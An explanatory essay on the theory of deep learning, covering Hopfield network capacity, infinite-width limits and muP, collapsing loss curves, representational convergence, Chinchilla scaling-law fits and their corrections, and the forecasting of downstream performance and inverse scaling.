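In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and recalls them from damaged copies. Simon and colleagues count his work among the origins of today's physics of deep learning. Each of the N neurons has the value +1 or −1. To store P patterns, one sets the connection between neurons i and j to

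w_ij = (ξ_i¹ξ_j¹ + ξ_i²ξ_j² + … + ξ_i^P ξ_j^P) / N,

where ξ_i² is the value of neuron i in pattern 2, and so on. Neurons that agree in most patterns get a positive connection. During recall, each neuron repeatedly adds up the signals from the others, weighted by these connections, and takes the sign of the total.

Suppose the patterns are random and the network starts exactly in pattern 1. That pattern's own term pushes each neuron towards the right value with strength 1. The other patterns add roughly P·N random terms of size 1/N, which mostly cancel and leave noise of typical size √(PN)/N = √(P/N), so the noise depends only on the ratio α = P/N. At α = 0.1 the noise is about 0.32, and it flips a given neuron with a probability of about 0.08%. At α = 0.2 the probability is about 1.3%.

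So far this looks like a gradual decline, but the estimate covers only the first step. Wrong neurons send wrong signals, which can flip more neurons. In the mid-1980s, physicists used methods from the theory of disordered magnets to work out where this process ends in an infinitely large network. Their result is a relative of the mean-field equation for a magnet. A stable state close to the stored pattern exists only if some positive number y satisfies

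erf(y)/y − (2/√π)·e^(−y²) = √(2α),

where erf is an S-shaped function derived from the bell curve. The left side never exceeds about 0.525, so α cannot exceed 0.525²/2, or about 0.138. Just below this capacity, the network recalls a pattern with about 1.6% of its neurons wrong. Just above it, the errors spread and the network drifts far from the pattern. (The method behind the equation, known as the replica method, is not fully rigorous.)

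A single neuron has no capacity, and a small network has no definite one. For ten neurons the formula gives 1.4 patterns, but the number the network can hold depends on which patterns they are. For a million neurons it gives about 138,000, and the particular choice of random patterns hardly matters. The patterns have to be random because the size of the noise depends on their being unrelated to each other, which is not true of faces or sentences.

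### Why averages settle down

Modern networks learn by gradual adjustment, but theorists also simplify them by averaging over many neurons. The variances of independent random quantities add, so if n of them each have a standard deviation of σ, their sum has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of √n·σ. Their average therefore has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If σ is as large as each quantity's mean, the average of 100 neurons is typically off by 10%, and the average of 10,000 neurons by 1%.

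The neurons in a layer start with independent random weights, so this applies directly to an untrained network. Training then makes the weights depend on each other through the data. Mean-field theories predict that the neurons in sufficiently wide layers still behave like independent draws from one distribution, and that how this distribution changes during training does not depend on the particular weights drawn at the start.

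A theorist also has to decide how to scale the total. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a sum of n independent numbers whose mean is zero. The sum grows without limit as n increases, but it shrinks to zero if divided by n and approaches a bell curve of fixed width if divided by √n. In a network, the choice of divisor determines what kind of infinite network results.

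### Two infinite networks

In some networks, the output is the sum of contributions from n neurons, divided by √n. The contributions are random at first, so the initial output is about the same size at any width. Training has to change the output by an amount that also does not depend on width, and it pushes all the neurons in a helpful direction, so their changes add up. If each contribution changes by δ, the output changes by n·δ/√n = √n·δ. A change of δ = 1/√n per neuron is therefore enough, which is 1% at a width of 10,000. In the infinite-width limit, which theorists call the lazy limit, the output changes even though the individual neurons do not.

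Because the parameters θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network accurately throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly each parameter affects the output for input x. Training then depends on the network only through the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

This is a measure of how similar two inputs look to the network. It is large if the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way. If training reduces the squared error in very small steps, the prediction for any input x changes at the rate

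df(x)/dt = Σ_i K(x, x_i) · (y_i − f(x_i)),

up to a constant. Each training example x_i, with correct answer y_i, pulls on the prediction in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to x. Statisticians call this kernel regression, and they know how to solve it. The target splits into components that the kernel merely rescales, each by its own factor λ, and the error in each component shrinks as e^(−λt). A component with ten times the λ disappears ten times as fast.

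This limit thus reduces a network with any number of parameters to a linear problem. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can use the limit to predict the average test error on arbitrary targets, and that it reproduces some known phenomena of deep learning, including scaling laws. But the hidden layers respond to an image exactly as they did when their weights were random, so the network learns no features. Predictions based on this limit often overestimate how much data real networks need.

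The other limit comes from dividing by n instead of √n. The output then changes by n·δ/n = δ, so each neuron has to change by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows. The random contributions at the start add up to only about √n/n, so the infinite network starts by outputting zero. In this rich, or feature-learning, limit, theorists track how the distribution of neurons changes. Groups of neurons specialise in different features of the data.

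Finite networks can behave either way. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the three directions used by the smaller network. The weights barely moved when the output was multiplied by 30, even though the loss fell, which is the behavior called lazy. Width alone therefore doesn't make a network lazy. Fine-tuning may be a real example of the lazy regime, since Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it changes language models in a nearly linear way.

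### Copying settings from small networks to large ones

Common software defaults lead to neither limit, because some parts of a network learn faster as it gets wider and others do not. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network, f(x) = V·U x, where U and V are lists of n weights. The entries of U start with a variance of 1 and those of V with a variance of 1/n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the error and does not grow with n. The new output contains the term θ(U·U)x, and U·U is a sum of n squares, so it is about n. Widening the network from 256 to 8,192 makes this term about 32 times as large. A lower learning rate would keep the term small, but in a transformer, other parts such as the word embeddings would then hardly learn.

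Maximal update parametrization (μP) scales the learning rate and initial weights by a separate rule for each layer. For a simple network trained with plain gradient descent, it multiplies the input layer's learning rate by n, divides the output layer's by n, and leaves the hidden layers' unchanged. It also initializes the output weights with variance 1/n². The troublesome term then becomes θ(U·U)x/n, which stays about the same size at every width. In transformers, μP divides attention logits by d instead of √d. The dot product of unrelated queries and keys grows like √d, but training correlates them, which makes it grow like d.

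These rules follow from requiring every layer to keep learning features at infinite width. They are also useful in practice. If a network's behaviour stabilises as it widens, its best learning rate should too, so an engineer can find that rate in a small network and use it in a larger one. With the usual defaults, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

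Yang and colleagues then tried the method on language models. They tuned a 13-million-parameter model and copied its settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters. The resulting model outperformed published BERT-large results, and the tuning took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 168 times as many. The tuning used 7% as much computation as the main training run, and the resulting model outperformed the published 6.7-billion-parameter version and did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter one.

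Some of the improvement in the GPT-3 comparison may have had nothing to do with the copied settings. Yang and colleagues retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different form of attention, and numerical problems forced them to train their own model at higher precision than the baseline. The method also does not work well for settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, and the evidence for transfer across depth or training time is experimental.

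Yang and colleagues point out that the best settings must converge much faster than the function the network computes. The settings transfer from small networks to large ones, so they must already be close to their limit in the small network. But if the function had also converged, the large network would behave like the small one and there would be no reason to train it. They compare the settings to a macroscopic variable and the function to a microscopic detail, but they have no explanation for the difference in speed. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly with width and largely determine the best settings.

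Networks get simpler in one respect as they grow, but perhaps not in the respect that matters most for understanding what a large model has learned.

### Do real networks approach the limit?

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether the function converges too. They trained networks of many widths under μP, mostly without repeating data, and used the widest network as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one. They compared losses, predictions on individual test examples, attention patterns and the distribution of activity across neurons.

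The width at which networks began to agree depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small synthetic images, a width of 128 was enough for a whole pass through the data. The width needed was about 512 on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, and about 4,000 for language models trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. All these widths are realistic, since the largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288.

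On the harder tasks, networks of different widths agreed early in training and then separated, the narrowest first. A wider network stayed close to the limit for longer, so the width needed for agreement increases with the length of training.

The averaging argument explains only part of the gap between narrow and wide networks. Random starting weights make each narrow network deviate differently, and averaging their outputs removes that noise. But the averaged narrow networks still performed worse than a single wide one. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width. In a lazy toy model, they traced it to the kernel. Narrowing the network hardly changed how fast it learned each component, but shifted more of the target into the slow components.

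They also fitted the loss late in training to C·N^(−β) + D, where N is the width. The fit was excellent, which supports the existence of a limit, because the fitted loss levels off at D as N grows. But β varied between tasks and was well away from 1, the value predicted by theories that treat a finite network as an infinite one with small corrections. So real networks seem to approach a limit, though theorists can't yet calculate how.

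All of this holds for a fixed amount of training, as Vyas and colleagues caution, but in practice developers train larger models on more data. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) increased model size and training time together. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and synthetic images, giving each size the amount of training that makes the best use of its computation. For each model, they subtracted an estimated floor L₀ from the loss, divided the result by its value at the end of training, and plotted it against x, the fraction of training completed. The curves for all sizes fell almost exactly on top of each other.

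Part of the explanation is short. Suppose that the loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens is

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν),

in suitable units. Computation is proportional to t·p, and for a given amount of it, the loss is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν). If training ends at that point, the final value of t^(−μ) is r·p^(−ν), with r = ν/μ. The rescaled loss is then

(r·x^(−μ)·p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) / (r·p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1).

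The model's size cancels out, so if μ and ν were both 0.5, for example, every model would be at 1.5 times its final excess loss a quarter of the way through training. The derivation assumes power laws and doesn't explain them. It also covers only a constant learning rate. For schedules that lower the rate, Qiu and colleagues needed a separate model of training noise.

When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, curves from different sizes differed less than repeated runs of the same size with different seeds. Dividing by the final loss removes much of the random variation, because a run that is unlucky late in training usually also finishes with a high loss. The collapse is sensitive to mistakes. For example, giving larger chess models slightly too much data separated the curves, though it barely affected how the final loss improved with computation.

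Qiu and colleagues called for tests on larger models. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Cerebras, tested models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The loss curves collapsed if models of different sizes had the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule and the same share of training over which the optimiser averages its updates. The curves of Meta's Llama-2 models, which don't meet these conditions, didn't collapse. When a numerical fault developed in a 1.8-billion-parameter run, its curve left the common path well before the raw loss began to rise.

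The derivation above probably doesn't fully explain the collapse in language models. It works only if one first subtracts the floor L₀, which is how Qiu and colleagues got their best collapse, but Bergsma and colleagues got theirs by dividing by the final loss without subtracting anything. The collapse also concerns only the loss. Two models on the same curve can differ in what they can do, just as a smooth fall in loss can accompany a sudden gain in accuracy.

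### The Discretization Hypothesis

To compute how heat spreads through a metal bar, an engineer divides the bar into short segments and time into short steps. A finer grid brings the answer closer to the true, continuous one but takes more computation. Many theorists similarly believe that most practical neural networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, a belief Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Width and depth correspond to the fineness of the grid, and perhaps learning rate, batch size and dataset size do too. On this view, enlarging a model mainly reduces the approximation error.

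They acknowledge that nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. But it can be tested, because if it is true, finite size should typically make a network worse, and its only benefit should be saving money. Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 under μP. Wider models did at least as well as narrower ones throughout training, apart from a brief stretch that may have been noise, since they trained each width only once.

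Simon and colleagues would consider the hypothesis refuted if finite size turned out to provide a general benefit that one could not get in any other way. This standard is very demanding, because it requires ruling out every other method. Vyas and colleagues found that some groups of narrow networks outperformed groups of wider ones when trained repeatedly on 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels. But this is a single, artificial setting, and stopping the training earlier might have helped the wide networks just as much.

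If the hypothesis is right, a frontier model may be easier to describe theoretically than a toy one. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they accept this limitation to get a simple account of realistic networks. In a network with 20 neurons, for example, averages are off by about 22%, so the network's behaviour depends on the starting weights of particular neurons. If a researcher sets the weights by hand, there is no random population to average over. An infinite solvable model could therefore resemble a frontier model more closely than a small working network does.

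This would be a reason to distrust some toy models, but not all. The superposition model that Liu and colleagues used to explain scaling laws, for example, relies on the average overlap between many directions, and such averages become more reliable as the number of features grows. The expectation is also only a forecast by people building the theory. Small networks have already reproduced several large-model phenomena, including training failures, and a theory that excluded small networks would lose some of its best test cases.

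### Which limit?

"Infinitely large" is ambiguous when several quantities grow at once. A standard example from random matrix theory is estimating the covariance matrix of N unrelated variables, each with a variance of 1, from P measurements. The matrix's eigenvalues, which give the variance along its main directions, should all be 1, and they approach 1 if P goes to infinity while N stays fixed. If P and N grow together and remain equal, the eigenvalues spread out between 0 and 4, however large both numbers get. With four times as many measurements as variables, they spread out between 0.25 and 2.25. Taking one limit after the other misses this dependence on the ratio of P to N.

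Simon and colleagues describe similar cases in neural networks. The behavior of networks without residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, depends on the ratio of depth to width. Networks with these connections have at least two infinite-depth limits. Activations change smoothly from layer to layer if each layer's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/depth, but wander randomly if it shrinks in proportion to 1/√depth. Transformers of these two kinds learn qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't clear which limit is more important. Until theorists settle this, they can't simply treat a finite transformer as an approximation to a single infinite one.

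Data may be a bigger problem. A model with infinitely many parameters and a fixed dataset can fit that dataset perfectly, so this limit can't reproduce how loss changes with model size. Bergsma and colleagues note that a common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. In a transformer of fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so a network ten times as wide has about 100 times as many parameters and trains on about 100 times as much data. The added width brings the network closer to the limit, but evidence from Vyas and colleagues suggests that the longer training takes it further away. It is unknown which effect is larger in frontier models. The collapse of loss curves suggests that a joint limit exists, but nobody has worked out what the network looks like in that limit.

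Showing that a limit exists also doesn't provide a way to calculate it. Theorists have two general solvable models of learning. Deep linear networks have nonlinear training dynamics but can only learn linear functions, while kernel methods learn nonlinear functions but only through linear dynamics. Simon and colleagues put the lack of a general solvable model with both nonlinear dynamics and nonlinear functions first in their list of the field's open problems.

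Averaging over neurons can remove the complexity that comes from random starting weights, but not the complexity the network has learned from its data. A single number can describe the capacity of Hopfield's network because its patterns are random. Describing a model trained on web text, even an infinitely wide one, would also require a theory of that text. Simon and colleagues agree that such a theory is necessary and list it as another open problem.

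### Do large models converge on the same representations?

Large models would also be easier to describe if they all came to represent the world alike, because one description would apply to many of them. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

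To compare two models, Huh and colleagues gave one a set of images and the other the matching captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the k nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the items with the most similar internal activations, and counted how many the two models shared. They also reported convergence on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. For the whole-arrangement measures, the score expected by chance grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wider models look more alike. Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have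 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to produce a high best score by chance.

Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeats the entire comparison many times to show what scores chance alone would produce. It counts only the amount by which the real score exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores.

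Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA, a standard whole-arrangement measure, and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Chance affects that measure much less, since two unrelated models would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. Agreement on the distances between close neighbours disappeared after the correction. The researchers therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because matching the whole arrangement would imply matching neighbours but not the reverse.

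Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how fine the comparison is. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger sets of items if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same, but holds steady if k grows in proportion. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand items but the closest 0.01% of a hundred thousand, so keeping k fixed makes the test much finer. The models seem to agree about broad neighbourhoods but disagree within them. If a vision model groups pictures of dogs together, one might expect a language model to group captions about dogs, but not necessarily to agree about which two dogs are most alike.

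## How well do small models predict large ones?

Forecasting a large model's behaviour requires only a quantity that changes regularly with scale, not a description of what the model has learned. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with empirical laws such as Kepler's, which astronomers used to predict planets' positions for decades before Newton explained them. However, a fitted curve doesn't show where it will stop working.

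### One extrapolation worked through

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with a formula now known as the Chinchilla scaling law,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no increase in either can lower, and the second term is the loss due to limited model size. The team put A at about 406 and α at about 0.34. For 10^8 parameters, N^0.34 is 10^2.72, or about 525, so the size term is 406/525 ≈ 0.77. It falls to about 0.35 at 10^9 parameters and 0.16 at 10^10. Each tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^(−0.34) ≈ 0.46, so the values at the two smaller sizes are enough to forecast the third.

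Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original formula described them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and their fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected values, A = 482 and α = 0.348, the size term hardly changes, at 0.80, 0.36 and 0.16 for the same three sizes. But the floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters drops from about 70 to about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the ratio of 20 holds under three ways of counting parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the original team's methods.

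The two fits nearly agree within the range of the data. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the original formula (before rounding) gives a loss of 2.160 and the corrected one gives 2.175. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, they give 1.79 and 1.88. That gap of about 0.09 is larger than the 0.06 by which further scaling could still lower the loss under the corrected formula.

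This problem can arise even when no one makes a mistake. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the same kind of law to separate samples of training runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor, which largely determines a distant forecast, varied widely. Assumptions about the floor can even change which design looks better. When they compared pre-norm transformers with an older design, post-norm, pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. If each design had its own floor, the fitted curves eventually crossed and post-norm did better, but if the two shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead.

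A good fit is also a poor guide to which formula to trust. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss and a rival for 99.8%, yet when both were extrapolated to bigger models, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times the rival's. The usual error bars don't solve this problem, because they assume that the formula is right. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show that standard confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the range of computation used for the fit.

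### Forecasts of loss made in advance

Despite these problems, developers have forecast the loss of large models well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training computation, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It used the fit to forecast GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss matched closely. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor the amount of computation.

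Public forecasts are better evidence. *About Delphi* describes a series of models from Marin, a team that develops language models in the open. Marin registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, based on runs with 300 times less computation. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. That percentage slightly overstates the accuracy, because most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't remove, but the forecast was still very good compared with the expected improvement. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 300-fold increase in computation up to that size would lower the loss from about 2.42 to 2.04, and 0.2% of the loss is about 0.004, or roughly 1% of that drop.

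In May 2026 the team reported the result of another registered forecast, for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252 and says that the finished run's loss was lower, which is good for the developers but still a forecasting error.

Several studies have found scaling laws unreliable when based on models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not fit a usable law. With 256 combinations, models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave a law that held at 268 million parameters. In the smallest models, only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at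 134 million parameters. A quick search therefore leaves small models further from their best loss than large ones, which distorts the curve. Copying settings from small models to large ones also requires finding good settings for the small ones first. A thorough search is practical because a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

### From loss to the score on a task

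A forecast of loss does not determine the score on any particular task, partly because the loss averages over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a certain kind of sum, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by 6.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.000007, which is too little to see in the loss curve even though the model has learned to do these sums.

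Even a model's loss on the task itself may not be enough to predict its accuracy. On a question with four options, one model might give the right option a probability of 0.30 and each wrong option less, so it answers correctly. A second model might give the right option 0.40 but a wrong one 0.45. The second model has a lower loss on the correct answer but answers incorrectly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong options.

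OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI reports that the predictions were accurate for one group and nearly as good for most of the others, but that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method needs problems that every model in the series solves at least once in many attempts, so it can't forecast abilities that the smaller models never show.

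Such successes are less common across a wide range of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change with loss. Scores improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit closely on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

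The results also depended on the details of the experiment. On a test of conversational question answering, either of two training datasets could look better, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one research group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. So 39% is a poor estimate of how often scaling is predictable in general. A task can look trendless because the models span too narrow a range of losses, as happened with one reading test. Lourie, Hu and Cho also allow that better methods may make more tasks predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple power law under controlled conditions. It also points out that post-training can make models with similar amounts of original training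 perform very differently, which makes finished frontier models harder to forecast.

Newer methods improve on the standard curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. However, its predictions explain almost nothing, because the network is itself hard to interpret.

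*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests models on benchmarks where small models score near zero, giving them varying amounts of help with each question. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that can't answer without it. The researchers fit accuracy as a function of both scale and help, then calculate what a larger model should score with no help. Their median error for the largest models was 4.3 percentage points, against 21 for a standard scaling law. The method relies on the trade-off between help and scale staying the same for models larger than those used in the fit.

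### Choosing training data

Developers often need to know only which option will be best, not its exact score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which training data will be best for larger ones. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results in small models also did so at a billion parameters, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests.

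Ranking datasets by the performance of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for the largest models in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The smaller models used roughly 2% of the computation of the largest. Eight methods based on scaling laws did no better for the same computation, although only they could in principle anticipate one dataset overtaking another at a larger scale. Some tests were much easier to predict than others. On an easy science test, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the computation gave consistently useful rankings, while on a reading test even the largest models gave useful ones only late in training. On two programming tests, small models' accuracy was almost useless for ranking datasets, but the probability they assigned to correct answers ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. Using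 probability instead of accuracy didn't help on two mathematics tests.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, looked at losses instead. They trained models on ten datasets and compared small ones with a 760-million-parameter model on six test sets. Datasets that lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model, which used 175 times less computation, generally lowered the large model's loss too. This held even on tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. At 40 million parameters, agreement remained high on four of the test sets but was weaker on the other two, which tested factual questions and reading. The ten datasets included sources as distinctive as Wikipedia, and a high correlation is easier to achieve with such different datasets than with the similar ones that "DataDecide" tested.

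Agreement on individual examples was less consistent. It was high for most examples in a test of everyday situations but lower in the reading test. Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image classifiers to estimate how each training image affects a large classifier's output. Estimates from a classifier 1,000 times smaller gave a correlation of 0.19 between predicted and actual losses, compared with 0.21 for estimates from the large classifier itself. Both correlations are low, so the method predicted poorly with either classifier, and size made little difference.

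*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, fitted formulas that convert losses into scores on 13 benchmarks, then used them to compare three mixtures of training data. The formulas ranked the mixtures in the reverse of the order measured in longer training runs with 1.5 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* nevertheless kept the proportions of the web-heavy mixture, which had scored worst in those runs, for models of up to 36 billion parameters. Showing which order holds at full size would require training all three mixtures at that size, an expense that small experiments are meant to avoid.

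Datasets may be especially hard to compare because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have about equal abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes and architectures differ. They therefore recommend small experiments for improving a model's design, but say these have limited power to predict the effects of new data.

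### Trends that reverse

On some tasks, larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 10% chance of winning $20 and a 90% chance of losing $100 has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 100 = −$88, so accepting it was a mistake even if the player won. In the prompt's correctly solved examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model could learn to judge by either the odds or the outcome. On test questions where the two disagree, accuracy was near chance for smaller models and fell below it at around 10^22 training operations.

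The models had probably learned the wrong rule, which was to judge by the outcome. That rule is easier than the right one, but a model still has to be fairly capable to learn it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed the decline. Performance on other tasks has also fallen and then recovered as models grew, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling.

Extrapolation can't predict reversals like this because the early measurements contain no sign of them. If four models of increasing size score 50%, 45%, 38% and 30%, any simple curve fitted to those scores will continue to fall. A curve that climbs to 95% at the next size fits the same four points just as well, and measuring those models more precisely would not rule it out. Someone who knew that two rules were competing might suspect a reversal, but they couldn't learn about the competition from the scores.

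Inverse scaling still occurs in recent models. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) tested four families of models that process images and text, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Total scores rose mostly steadily with size, but in 375 cases a larger model did worse on a subtask. In 87% of the affected combinations of family and subtask, accuracy went both up and down as size increased, rather than declining steadily. Some of this is probably noise. If two models each had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 20-question subtask, the larger would score at least 25 percentage points (five questions) lower about 8% of the time.

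*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by an average of 66.1% to 41.5%. The researchers selected these problems because the small models did better on them, so the gap probably overstates the real difference. The title's claim that limiting answer length reverses the ranking suggests that the large models may fail because of how they answer rather than because they lack the ability.

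The best candidate for a reversal that has persisted in frontier models is in forecasting. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models make better forecasts when judged on yes-or-no questions, but worse ones under a score that accounts for the full range of outcomes they consider possible. It attributes this to overcommitment and says the trend had not turned around in the frontier models of the time. Both scores came from the same outputs, so the choice of score determined whether the models appeared to improve. The models differed in post-training as well as scale. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea from model size to the amount of reasoning, with tasks designed so that accuracy falls as models reason more before answering.

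### Why can't theorists derive the exponents?

Researchers have to measure the scaling exponents α and β by training models. Theorists can calculate exponents for some solvable models, but only by making assumptions about the data. They still lack a theory of real text and a general solvable model of feature learning. The exponents also depend on whether data or model size is the bottleneck. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws as one of ten open directions.

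Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) say in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the scaling exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text. They propose one for cases where the amount of training data limits performance. It uses two measurable properties of text, which are how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer.

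A rough argument shows how two such properties could determine an exponent. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−b). An estimate from D tokens has random error of about 1/√D, so a correlation is detectable only if n^(−b) is larger than this, which means up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)). If the remaining avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−g) with the length of usable context, the loss above the floor will fall as

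(D^(1/(2b)))^(−g) = D^(−g/(2b)).

For example, if b = 1 and g = 0.5, the exponent would be 0.25, which can be calculated without training a network.

Cagnetta and colleagues report a close match, with no adjustable constants, for two kinds of small transformer trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia text. They derive an exponent, but only for one bottleneck and two fairly uniform datasets. A frontier model learns from a mixture of web pages, code and other material, and its size is also a bottleneck. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It derives the power-law form of scaling through a series of explicit assumptions, but leaves the exponents' numerical values to future theory.

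Deriving the exponents would make forecasts more precise. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of α at about 0.02. For a model 10,000 times larger than the largest one measured, an error of that size changes the predicted size term by a factor of 10,000^0.02, or about 1.2. With a derivation, unlike a fitted curve, we could also predict how a new dataset would change the curve before anyone trained on it, and we could tell from its assumptions when the law should fail.

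### Averages and particular behaviours

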